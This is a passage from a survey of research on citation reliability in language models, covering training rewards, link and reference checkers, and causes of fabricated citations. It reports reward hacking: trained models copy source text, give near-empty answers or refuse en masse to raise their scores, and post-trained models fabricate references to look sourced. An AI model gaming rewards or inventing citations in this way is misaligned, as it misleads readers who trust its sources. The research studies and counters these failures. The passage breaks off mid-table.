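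Refusing to answer is the extreme case of claiming little, and it is sometimes right. If a refusal earns the same reward as a wrong answer, training does not encourage the model to admit that its search failed. Zhang and colleagues first tried a small fixed reward for refusing. In one run, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.05 and a wrong answer 0. The model, which had no prior training on examples, ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions and answering none correctly. Refusing takes much less work than a search over several steps, and it always earns the small reward.

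Their solution is to give a larger reward for refusing questions the model is likely to get wrong. They estimate the probability $p$ that an earlier version of the model answers a question correctly, and set the basic reward for refusing at $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a $p$ of 0.3, the reward is about 0.21 for refusing and 0.3 on average for answering, so the model should try to answer. With a $p$ of 0.05, the reward for refusing is 0.45, so refusing is clearly better. During training, the software lowers the rewards for refusing if the model refuses more often than expected and raises them if it refuses less often.

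With this method and fine-tuning on examples, the model refused 19.2% of questions. It was right on 66.2% of those it answered, compared with 55.9% for a model that received no reward for refusing. The share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing improved reliability by a similar amount but reduced correct answers to 48.8%.

Zhang and colleagues point out a risk in tying refusals to what the model already knows. Language models tend to know less about minority cultures and people underrepresented in their training data, so users who ask about them may get more refusals.

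### Copying the source

Copying sentences from the documents, which earned near-perfect scores under ALCE, is probably the most tempting trick. Shao and colleagues give word-for-word copying as an example of what their system can catch during training. The model that revises the rubrics can add a criterion against copying when it appears in a group of answers.

Judges' instructions can also encourage copying. DeepRubric's description of a fully supported claim includes the sentence "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical," and requires only that the snippet support most of the information in the claim. A judge that followed these instructions literally would score a near-copy above an accurate summary, and might rate a sentence as fully supported despite one wrong detail.

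Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured what happens when a model trains on support alone. Their experiments don't involve citation markers. The reward is simply the share of sentences in an answer that a checking model finds supported by the retrieved passages. Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that the model copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that pass the check, and $s_a$ the share of the model's own sentences that pass. The reward is then

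$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Since copied sentences pass more often, $R$ rises whenever the model copies more, even if its own sentences are no more reliable than before. On ASQA, one of the ALCE question sets, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. In another collection, human labelers judged 12.2% of original sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

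Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and then tried two common defences: a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and a penalty for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA. An "empty" sentence is one the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
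|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the support reward alone, the score was almost perfect, but the answers shrank to a copied phrase or sentence and contained far fewer of the expected facts. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but the model refused to answer more than twice as often. With the copying penalty, it refused even more, declining nearly two thirds of the questions. The checker accepted these refusals, just as it had accepted the copied text.

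GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. If a good answer contains a copied sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, nearly the same share as the 75.5% of supported sentences that the model had written itself.

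Pham and colleagues therefore changed both the reward and the unit of comparison. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of it consists of word-for-word matches with the passages, counting only matches of at least five words.
- The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- The checker gives it a probability $p$ of more than 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

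The credit is $1 - \ln p / \ln 0.5$, where $p$ is the checker's confidence, so it rises from 0 at $p = 0.5$ to 1 at $p = 1$. A sentence with a $p$ of 0.6 earns 0.26 and one with 0.9 earns 0.85. The software then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group's eight answers. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always ranks last, so training never makes it more likely, however good the rest of its answer is.

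The tests of this method covered four models and five sets of questions. Compared with the untrained models, the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38% in the median case, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The other training methods reduced the error rate almost as much, by 31% to 36%, but nearly always with more copying, shorter or emptier answers, or more refusals. The new method made copying, empty sentences and refusals less common in every combination of model and question set.

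People who checked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions found 24.8% of the sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. That is a useful improvement, but about a quarter of the sentences were still unsupported, and the model is weak by current standards.

The method has some gaps. Its test for copying compares strings, so a close paraphrase passes, although Pham and colleagues found that such near-copies usually became rarer too. The trained models also refuse less often when the passages don't contain the answer, the behaviour Zhang and colleagues set out to prevent. And copying is sometimes useful. Quote-Tuning encourages it so that readers can verify the wording, and Pham and colleagues accept that a plain support reward suits applications that call for quotations. But a model that only copies can't combine several sources or explain what they mean for the question.

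### What the judge gets to read

In most of these systems, the judge receives only a snippet of the source. DR Tulu's judge receives the text stored under the cited identifier, which for a search result is a short extract from a web page or paper. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each document is a passage of 100 words.

A judge that sees only the snippet can reward a misleading citation, because it may be missing the same context the model missed, such as the engineers' doubts about the Marrow Bay sewer or the outcome of *Byrd v. State*. It can also reject a good citation when the supporting paragraph is on the page but not in the snippet. Training on snippets therefore teaches a model to stay close to the extract, which is useful, but gives it little reason to read the rest of the source.

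Shao and colleagues also wrote instructions for a judge that checks citations in finished reports. When only a source's title is available, they tell the judge to count the claim as supported if the title suggests that the paper is likely to be relevant. This may be a sensible way to handle missing text, but it tests whether the source is on topic, not whether it supports the claim.

Snippets also complicate comparisons with commercial systems. OpenAI's Deep Research had a citation precision of 77.4% and a recall of 43.1% on the scientific questions, well below DR Tulu's scores. But Deep Research links to whole pages, so the evaluators had to download each page and give the judge its text. DR Tulu cites the exact extract, which is easier for a judge to check. Some of the difference in scores may come from the citation format rather than better use of sources.

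A high score covers only the cited sentences, which may not include the most important statement in an answer. Shao and colleagues print a report by DR Tulu on how a particular mutation in the gene CACNA1A causes disease. The report concludes that the mutation most likely gives the protein a harmful new activity, but this conclusion is outside the citation tags. The tagged sentences next to it make more modest claims, for example that a database lists the mutation as pathogenic and that mutations of this general type are associated with a form of migraine. The report presents its conclusion as an inference and notes that it found no direct experiment on this mutation. Still, a reader who sees citations all around the conclusion could easily assume that the sources state it.

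### Rewarding the right paper

If the correct source is known in advance, training doesn't need a judge. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes sentences from recent computer science papers and removes the citation from each. The model then has at most five actions, such as running a search or inspecting a result, to find the missing paper on Semantic Scholar. It can choose only a paper that its searches returned, so it can't invent one. The reward is 1 if it chooses the paper that the original author cited and 0 otherwise.

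Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on only 350 such sentences. On 299 test sentences from papers published in 2025, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. That is close to GPT-5.4-mini's 63.7%, though Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0% without the extra training. The small model also improved on biomedical papers, from 42.9% to 54.1%, even though it was trained only on computer science.

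Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of the sentences after training, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. The absolute figures would probably be lower for an ordinary selection of citations, because Choi and colleagues kept only those that a simple search based on the sentence could find. Searching for the sentence's first eight content words and taking the top result already gave the right paper 35.5% of the time.

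A model can't earn this reward by copying text, citing everything or saying little, because only the paper the author cited counts as correct. The reward also serves the aim of giving credit, which Silvello emphasised, better than a reward for citing any source that agrees with the claim. But it measures agreement with the author's choice rather than support for the sentence. A model may earn nothing for citing another paper that supports the sentence equally well, and the author's choice may be poor. The reward also works only for sentences where a human author has already cited a source, whereas a reward for support can be applied to any claim a model writes.

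None of these rewards tests whether the model relied on the source when it wrote the claim. SelfCite comes closer, because it rewards a citation when removing the cited text makes the model's statement less likely. ATTRICITE's task does not allow such a test, because the model receives a finished sentence and has to find a source for it. Choi and colleagues describe the task as one step towards faithful attribution and leave a separate check to determine whether the paper supports the sentence.

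## The case for checking citations after they are written

Internal citation, retrieval and citation rewards all change how a model writes, but all leave some bad citations. Advocates of checking afterwards argue that a separate program can test the finished text, however its citations were produced. The program can request a web address, look up a title in a catalogue, or show a second model the claim and its source. Developers can add such a check to any model without retraining it, including commercial models whose weights only their makers can change.

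Readers could also check citations themselves, but most of them don't.

### How often readers check

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates above the ordinary results. People clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits to these pages. The researchers rebuilt the pages by repeating the searches in April and counted only the first three sources, so the study may have missed some clicks.

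In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked a tiny sample of 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Many searches are too trivial to be worth checking, but these students had a reason to look at the references and still didn't check much. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%.

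Two randomised experiments suggest that citations raise trust whether or not that trust is warranted. In the first, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot, which gave answers with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw links that belonged to other people's questions. Participants hovered over a citation's number to see its address, which was the study's measure of checking, in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Answers with random links still earned more trust than answers without links, though less than answers with relevant ones.

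In the second, much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed AI search answers to 4,927 US adults. Reference links increased trust by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid. Developers therefore can't rely on readers to catch bad citations, which is a good reason to have software check them.

### Dead links and invented links

The simplest check is whether a link works. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links on a large scale and tried to separate "stale" links, which once led to real pages that have since disappeared, from "hallucinated" links, which never led anywhere.

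Their software requested each address and classed it as non-resolving if the connection failed or the server returned any error except code 403, which often means that a site is blocking automated visitors. It then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The link counted as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none.

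The first set of links came from reports that ten systems wrote for a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Rao and colleagues report that it contains 53,090 links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes links from the 13 systems they left out of the analysis. Seven of the ten systems appear here.

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
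| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve and 3% to 13% counted as hallucinated. All ten have since been superseded. Some of the links broke because web pages normally move or disappear over time. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that over 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer lead to the material originally cited.

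Rao and colleagues pooled the links by type of system and found that 10.7% of those from deep research agents were hallucinated, against 4.8% for models with ordinary search. They suggest that an agent working in many steps may blend the addresses of several pages into one that doesn't exist. But the 10.7% mostly reflects Google's Gemini agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the links from the two agents tested. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the average model with ordinary search and all four of OpenAI's search models.

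The second set contains 168,021 links from three newer models' answers to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of these links, 8.2% did not resolve. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The highest rate for a single model in a large field was 17.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in medicine.

However, the software took these links from the part of each provider's response that reports what the search tool found, not from the text of the answers, so they are not quite citations. A model can hardly have invented an address that its search tool returned, which means this set mainly shows how often search results are dead links. The evidence for invented links comes from the first set.

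### Is 3% to 13% a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds. This is doubtful because the Wayback Machine doesn't archive the whole web, so a real page that vanished before anyone saved it counts as hallucinated. They concede this in a footnote, but elsewhere they reverse the error, writing that gaps in the archive can make hallucinated links look stale.

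They also say they left out many doubtful links, some of which must be broken. To test this, they opened 600 unclassified links from the second set in a real browser. Of the links that had returned a 403 error, 99.7% led to a working site, even if the site blocked the visitor. Leaving out links with 403 errors therefore hides very few broken ones.

The same test showed an error in the other direction. The main study counts every failed connection as non-resolving, but 52% of the links with failed connections opened working sites in a browser. The test included only 65 such links, so the exact share is uncertain, but the study probably classified some live pages without an archived copy as hallucinated.

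The results for four OpenAI search models are also odd, because the archive had no copy of any of their combined 110 or so non-resolving links. Rao and colleagues conclude that these models fabricate every link that fails. That may be true, but a model that searches the web should occasionally cite a page that has since disappeared. A stray bracket or tracking code at the end of an address could also make the link to a real page fail both on the server and in the archive.

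The problem is still real, and the 13.3% rate for Gemini's agent is too high to attribute to archive gaps alone without better evidence. But the true rates could be either lower or higher than reported.

### What urlhealth does

Rao and colleagues turned their check into a free tool called urlhealth, which consists of 83 lines of code. It gives each link one of four labels:

- **Live:** the server returns code 200, which means that it delivered a page.
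- **Dead:** the server returns code 404, "not found", but the Wayback Machine has a copy.
- **Likely hallucinated:** the server returns 404 and there is no copy.
- **Unknown:** anything else, such as a blocked request or a failed connection.

According to its PyPI page, *urlhealth* also returns the address of the archived copy, so a system could cite that copy instead of a dead page. The tool uses its two negative labels only for 404 errors, which avoids some of the false alarms in the main study.

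In the main test of urlhealth, three models answered 435 of the expert questions and could call the tool while they worked. When the tool flagged a link, the model could look for another source and check again. The table compares the share of broken links before and after. The fourth column combines the "dead" and "likely hallucinated" labels in the detailed results.

| Model | Before | After, as reported | After, dead plus likely hallucinated | Unknown |
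|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The reported figures don't match the study's own definitions. The study defines a non-resolving link as either stale or hallucinated, but its 0.6% figure for GPT-5.1 includes only stale links. Another 1.8% were likely hallucinated, which brings the total to 2.4% and makes the improvement about sevenfold, not the 26-fold Rao and colleagues report. The figures for Gemini and Claude match neither the stale links alone nor the total. Using the totals, non-resolving links became about nine times rarer for Gemini and ten times rarer for Claude, which is still a large improvement for such a simple tool.

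In the browser test, 8.5% to 13.5% of unknown links were also broken, depending on the model. If the same rates held in the final answers, about 4.6% of GPT-5.1's links were broken, as were about 2% of the other two models' links.

The "before" and "after" links may also differ for reasons other than the checking. GPT-5.1 had 46.4 links per question in the original run and 11.1 with the tool, perhaps because the first figure counts search results and the second counts citations. A fairer comparison would use citations from the same draft before and after correction.

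The tool also depends on the model acting on its warnings. In a preliminary experiment, the much smaller GPT-5-nano called urlhealth but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated links remained. This seems avoidable, because a program outside the model could delete any link that fails the check. The claim would then have no source, but the reader could see that it had none.

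A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. Code 200 means only that the server sent a page, and some sites send one even when the requested page doesn't exist. The parking charges page cited in the first Marrow Bay answer would pass a link check, as did every GPT-5.4 link in Onweller and colleagues' experiment. Correcting a link can even hide a problem, because if a model replaces an invented address with a real but unhelpful page, the link passes and a reader who clicks it no longer gets an obvious warning.

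### Checking a reference's details

Scholarly references often have no link to test, so a checker has to search for the work. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this in stages. One model reads the PDF and separates each reference into fields such as title, authors and venue. The system then compares the reference with those it has already verified, and accepts it at once if it is similar enough to one of them. Otherwise it searches Google, opens the top results and has another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare their details with the reference. If they don't match, the system tries Google Scholar and publishers' pages before it calls the reference fake.

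"Fake" here covers both works that don't exist and real works cited with the wrong authors or venue. Despite the paper's subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", the system doesn't test whether a cited work supports the claim it's cited for.

CiteAudit was right about 96.6% of references in a test set where most of the fakes were real references that the researchers had altered. On references from real manuscripts, it was right 94.9% of the time. It caught 444 of the 467 fakes in this set, but also flagged 149 genuine references, so a quarter of its warnings were false.

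In ordinary use, the share of false warnings would be much higher, because fakes are much rarer. They made up 14% of the real-manuscript test, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were to non-existent works. Among 10,000 references at that rate, CiteAudit would catch about 37 of the 39 non-existent works and wrongly flag about 510 genuine ones, so only about one warning in fifteen would be right. The share of correct warnings would be somewhat higher in practice, since CiteAudit also catches wrong authors and venues, which Zhao and colleagues didn't count. An editor could still use the list, because checking 550 references by hand is far less work than checking 10,000, but it would be a mistake to reject papers automatically because of these warnings.

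General-purpose models did worse, sometimes much worse, on real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the altered references but flagged almost half of the genuine references in the second set, and its F1 score fell from 0.955 to 0.331. Shi and colleagues looked into such failures and found that models told to search the web didn't reliably do so. A fixed program that always runs the search avoids this and leaves a record that someone can inspect.

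### Checking and correcting the claim

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) present an early system for checking support, which they built on Google's PaLM model. RARR takes a finished text and generates questions about each part of it. In one example, a passage states that people's noses switch between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. RARR generates a question about how often nostrils switch, searches Google and picks the most relevant extract of up to four sentences. PaLM then checks whether the text and the extract give the same answer to the question. The extract gives two hours, so PaLM changes the number and leaves the rest alone. The final text comes with up to five extracts as evidence.

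Human judges rated the share of sentences that the evidence fully supported:

| Original text | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% |
| PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| Conversational answers from LaMDA, another Google model | 13.2% | 28.3% |

The gains were modest, and most sentences still lacked full support. RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. A rival editor, EFEC, raised support to about 50% in all three cases, but often by cutting a passage down to one sentence. It preserved the original meaning in 6% to 40% of texts, compared with at least 90% for RARR. The incentive to claim less, which distorts citation rewards, evidently affects editing too.

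Corrections can also introduce errors. One text correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed NBC to MeTV. The new sentence might look better supported than the original. RARR used PaLM, which is long out of date, and a current model would probably avoid this mistake, but any system that edits text to fit a search result depends on finding the right result.

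### Searching for the paper that belongs there

Scholarly claims are harder to check because the evidence may be deep inside a long paper. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o whether a paper was the right one for a passage. It accepted 16% or 17% of the correct citations when given the abstract, and 36% to 38% when given the full text. It never accepted a wrong citation, but it rejected too many correct ones to be of much use.

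CiteGuard hides the citation and searches for the paper that should be there, much like the model in ATTRICITE. It can search Semantic Scholar by title and abstract, search inside the text of papers, and retrieve the sentences around the passage. It then selects a paper, which a user can compare with the one cited in the draft.

On 130 passages from computer science papers, the best version chose the same paper as the original author 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people. Part of the improvement over an earlier system came from searching inside papers, because abstracts often omit the relevant detail. On passages from biomedicine, physics and mathematics, and on longer passages, its advantage over that system was only about three percentage points.

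At human-level performance, CiteGuard's suggestions would differ from the authors' own citations about a third of the time. Not all of these differences are errors. With one model, Kimi-K2, CiteGuard's first suggestion matched the author's choice 59.7% of the time, but human annotators found it suitable 71.6% of the time. A mismatch is therefore a reason to recheck a citation, but only weak evidence that it is wrong.

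*ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines searching and checking in one system. The system reads a draft paragraph, marks the places that need a citation and identifies what purpose each citation should serve, such as introducing a method or supporting a result. It then searches Semantic Scholar and checks whether a candidate paper fits the claim. If none does, it records why the search failed and tries again with different keywords.

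ReCite can't cite a paper that isn't in the database, so the remaining problem is real papers cited in the wrong place. On 200 paragraphs from recent computer science papers, it had a strict F1 score of 39.2%, compared with 33.1% for the best general-purpose model. Strict scoring counts a citation as correct only if it is in the right position and matches the paper the author cited there. When a language-model judge could also accept suitable alternatives, ReCite scored 55.1%.

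The checking step contributed surprisingly little. In a slightly weaker version of ReCite, replacing the model trained to check candidates with an untrained one lowered the strict score by only 1.1 points and the lenient score by 4.3. Making the same change to the search planner lowered the strict score by 21.7 points. This may be because the checker is given only a paper's title, abstract and other catalogue details, so it can rule out a paper on the wrong subject but can't confirm a figure that appears only in the results section.

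### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose that a fraction $w$ of a model's citations are wrong, and that a checker wrongly passes a fraction $m$ of those. The share of all citations that are wrong and get through is then

$$w \times m.$$

If 10% of citations are wrong and the checker misses a fifth of them, only 2% of all citations are undetected errors. But developers usually measure the miss rate $m$ on a test set of ordinary errors, and it may be much higher for the writing model's errors. If the checker misreads the same sentences as the writer, $m$ is close to 1 and the check catches almost no errors. The close agreement between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 as graders suggested that even different models may share errors.

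There is little evidence on how much it matters for citations when the same model writes and checks the text. RARR used PaLM to check both PaLM's own text and text by GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues report similar trends for both. This suggests that sharing a model did little harm in this case, though they didn't design the experiment to test that.

The RARR paper reports that a checker can miss an error when its search query repeats it. One text said that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence turned up an article that agreed. RARR's more neutral question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", turned up a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. The neutral question got a lower overall score because RARR then had to change more of the text.

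A checker can also rely on the same evidence as the writer or the judge that grades it. The judge that produces ReCite's lenient score receives the same kind of catalogue details as ReCite's checker, so neither would detect a contradiction between a paper's abstract and its body.

A link checker has an advantage here, because a server's response doesn't depend on any language model's judgment. Using a different model to check whether a source supports a claim may help, but not if both models read the same incomplete extract. If the passage about Marrow Bay's sewer ends with "Engineers have found a crack in the Harbour Street sewer", even an excellent checker may accept that the bacteria came from there. It would need the full article to see the next sentence, in which the engineers say they don't yet know whether they did.

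## Whether fabricated citations come from ignorance or from training incentives

The reason models fabricate citations affects which remedy will work, although a checker can delete a fabricated citation whatever its cause. If models invent sources because they don't know the real ones, giving them a search engine should fix most of the problem. But if training has taught them to make answers look sourced, they may still invent sources whenever a search finds nothing useful.

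Fabricated citations can come from both ignorance and training incentives, because the two explain different parts of the failure. Ignorance explains why a citation is wrong, but not why the model gives one instead of saying it doesn't know a source.

### Sources a model is unlikely to know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically why a base model, one that has only been through pre-training, must make some errors of this kind. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can be turned into a classifier for this task by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose the test is an equal mix of true statements and random plausible errors, and the classifier gets a share $c$ of them wrong. Then the share of false statements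 that the model writes is at least

$$2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of true statements, $|E|$ the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration that is normally small after pre-training. With birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. No pattern connects a name to a date, so the classifier does badly on people it has hardly read about, and the model must therefore often write wrong dates for them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

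References, like birthdays, are hard to infer from other facts. A paper's subject doesn't determine its authors, year or page numbers, and many papers appear only rarely in the training data. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

Models fabricate more citations where they probably had less training data. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four academic fields. All ten had fabrication rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher when asked for recent work than for foundational work. Naser also describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 28% to 29% of its references on less well-known mental disorders, such as body dysmorphic disorder, but only 6% on major depression.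 Rao and colleagues list restricted content and work published after a model's training cutoff as further gaps.

If ignorance were the only cause, search should remove nearly all of these errors. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with follow-up questions from another model. Outside programming, they counted a claim as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or the source didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it.

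Search therefore halved the rate, which fits the ignorance account, but the remaining 30% is weak evidence for incentives. Many of these claims cite a real source for details it doesn't contain. In one example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A model can make that mistake by misreading or misremembering, as the legal research tools did with real cases.

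A cleaner test is to ask a retrieval system questions whose answers are known to be missing from its documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls any answer to such a question a "canary violation". The answer may be true, but it most likely comes from the model's weights. According to the paper, ordinary accuracy tests miss this behaviour because answers from the weights are often correct for well-known facts.

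### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why models answer when they don't know. Suppose a test asks which paper first reported a finding, and a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The expected score for guessing is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p,$$

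so guessing beats abstaining however small $p$ is. If $p$ is 0.1, a model that guesses on 100 such questions scores about 10 points and gives about 90 wrong references. A model that admits it doesn't know gives no wrong references and scores zero.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing becomes

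$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guess with a $p$ of 0.1 has an expected score of −0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points and the expected score is −8. Abstaining still scores zero, so it is now the better choice.

The incentive is even stronger if the grader rewards sources without opening them. A fabricated citation then scores as high as a real one, so the score doesn't depend on $p$.

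Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. This is the main reason to expect some fabrication to continue even with better tools.

Their evidence that real scoring works like this comes from ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at best. None of the ten is a test of citations, though. They also show that guessing raises expected scores on such tests, but not how far developers' training rewards it. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, but they report no experiment in which they changed a model's reward.

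### What human raters prefer

Developers often train models on human preferences, so it matters whether people prefer answers with more citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims. In their model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. A one-unit increase in either, on their normalised scale, multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.3, so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

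Expert raters, by contrast, penalised extra citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. After controlling for the length and content of the answers, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points. A smaller set of 169 comparisons showed the same pattern. Extra citations lowered an answer's chance of winning even more, by 12.8 points, when the rater was Skywork-Critic, a model trained to score answers for other models' training.

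So whether preference training rewards adding more citations depends on who the raters are, and perhaps on whether they can check the sources. Neither study shows how raters treat invented references, because the models compared generally worked from retrieved documents.

### The same models before and after post-training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive account by following the same models through training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks sourced. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

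The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine, with 100 of each of three kinds per field:

- **Known:** the relevant work exists and many others cite it.
- **Obscure:** the work exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so a model is unlikely to remember it.
- **Unanswerable:** no such work exists, so any citation offered for it is fabricated.

The main analysis used three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each at four stages: base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and final release. The last three stages count as post-training. The models had no search tools. Naboulsi later added three more models, including two versions of Qwen2.5-72B, for a total of fifteen.

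On obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. With fifteen models, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Base models hardly cite at all, and an answer with no citations counts as free of fabrication, which can make it look as though post-training made the models far less honest. The table covers all kinds of questions and prompts. Its last column, calculated from Naboulsi's figures, shows approximately what share of the answers with citations contained a fabricated one.

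| Model | Stage | Answers with citations | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabricated, as a share of answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |

In two of the three families, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fake one after post-training as before. The models mainly learned to give sources, without learning to give only real ones. For the smallest model, the share of answers with citations that contained a fake rose, perhaps partly because those answers contained more citations.

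### Asking for citations

Naboulsi also tested each model by changing only the prompt. The four prompts were the question alone, the question with a request for at least two academic citations, the question with permission to be unsure, and the question with a request for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs.

Requesting citations raised the estimated rate of fabrication in post-trained models by 39.5 points, from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models, the rate fell by 8.3 points, from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. The difference between these changes, 47.8 points, is the interaction that Naboulsi considers the study's clearest result. With fifteen models, it was 41.5 points. But the added Qwen base model behaved much like a post-trained model, fabricating in 47.8% of answers to the bare question and 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why.

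The extra room for citations in longer answers does not seem to explain the increase alone. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, the rate was 45.5%, about 28 points below the rate when the prompt asked for citations.

The next table shows the share of answers with a fabricated citation for the twelve original models, base and post-trained together.

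| Question | Bare question | Citations requested | Uncertainty permitted | Long answer requested |
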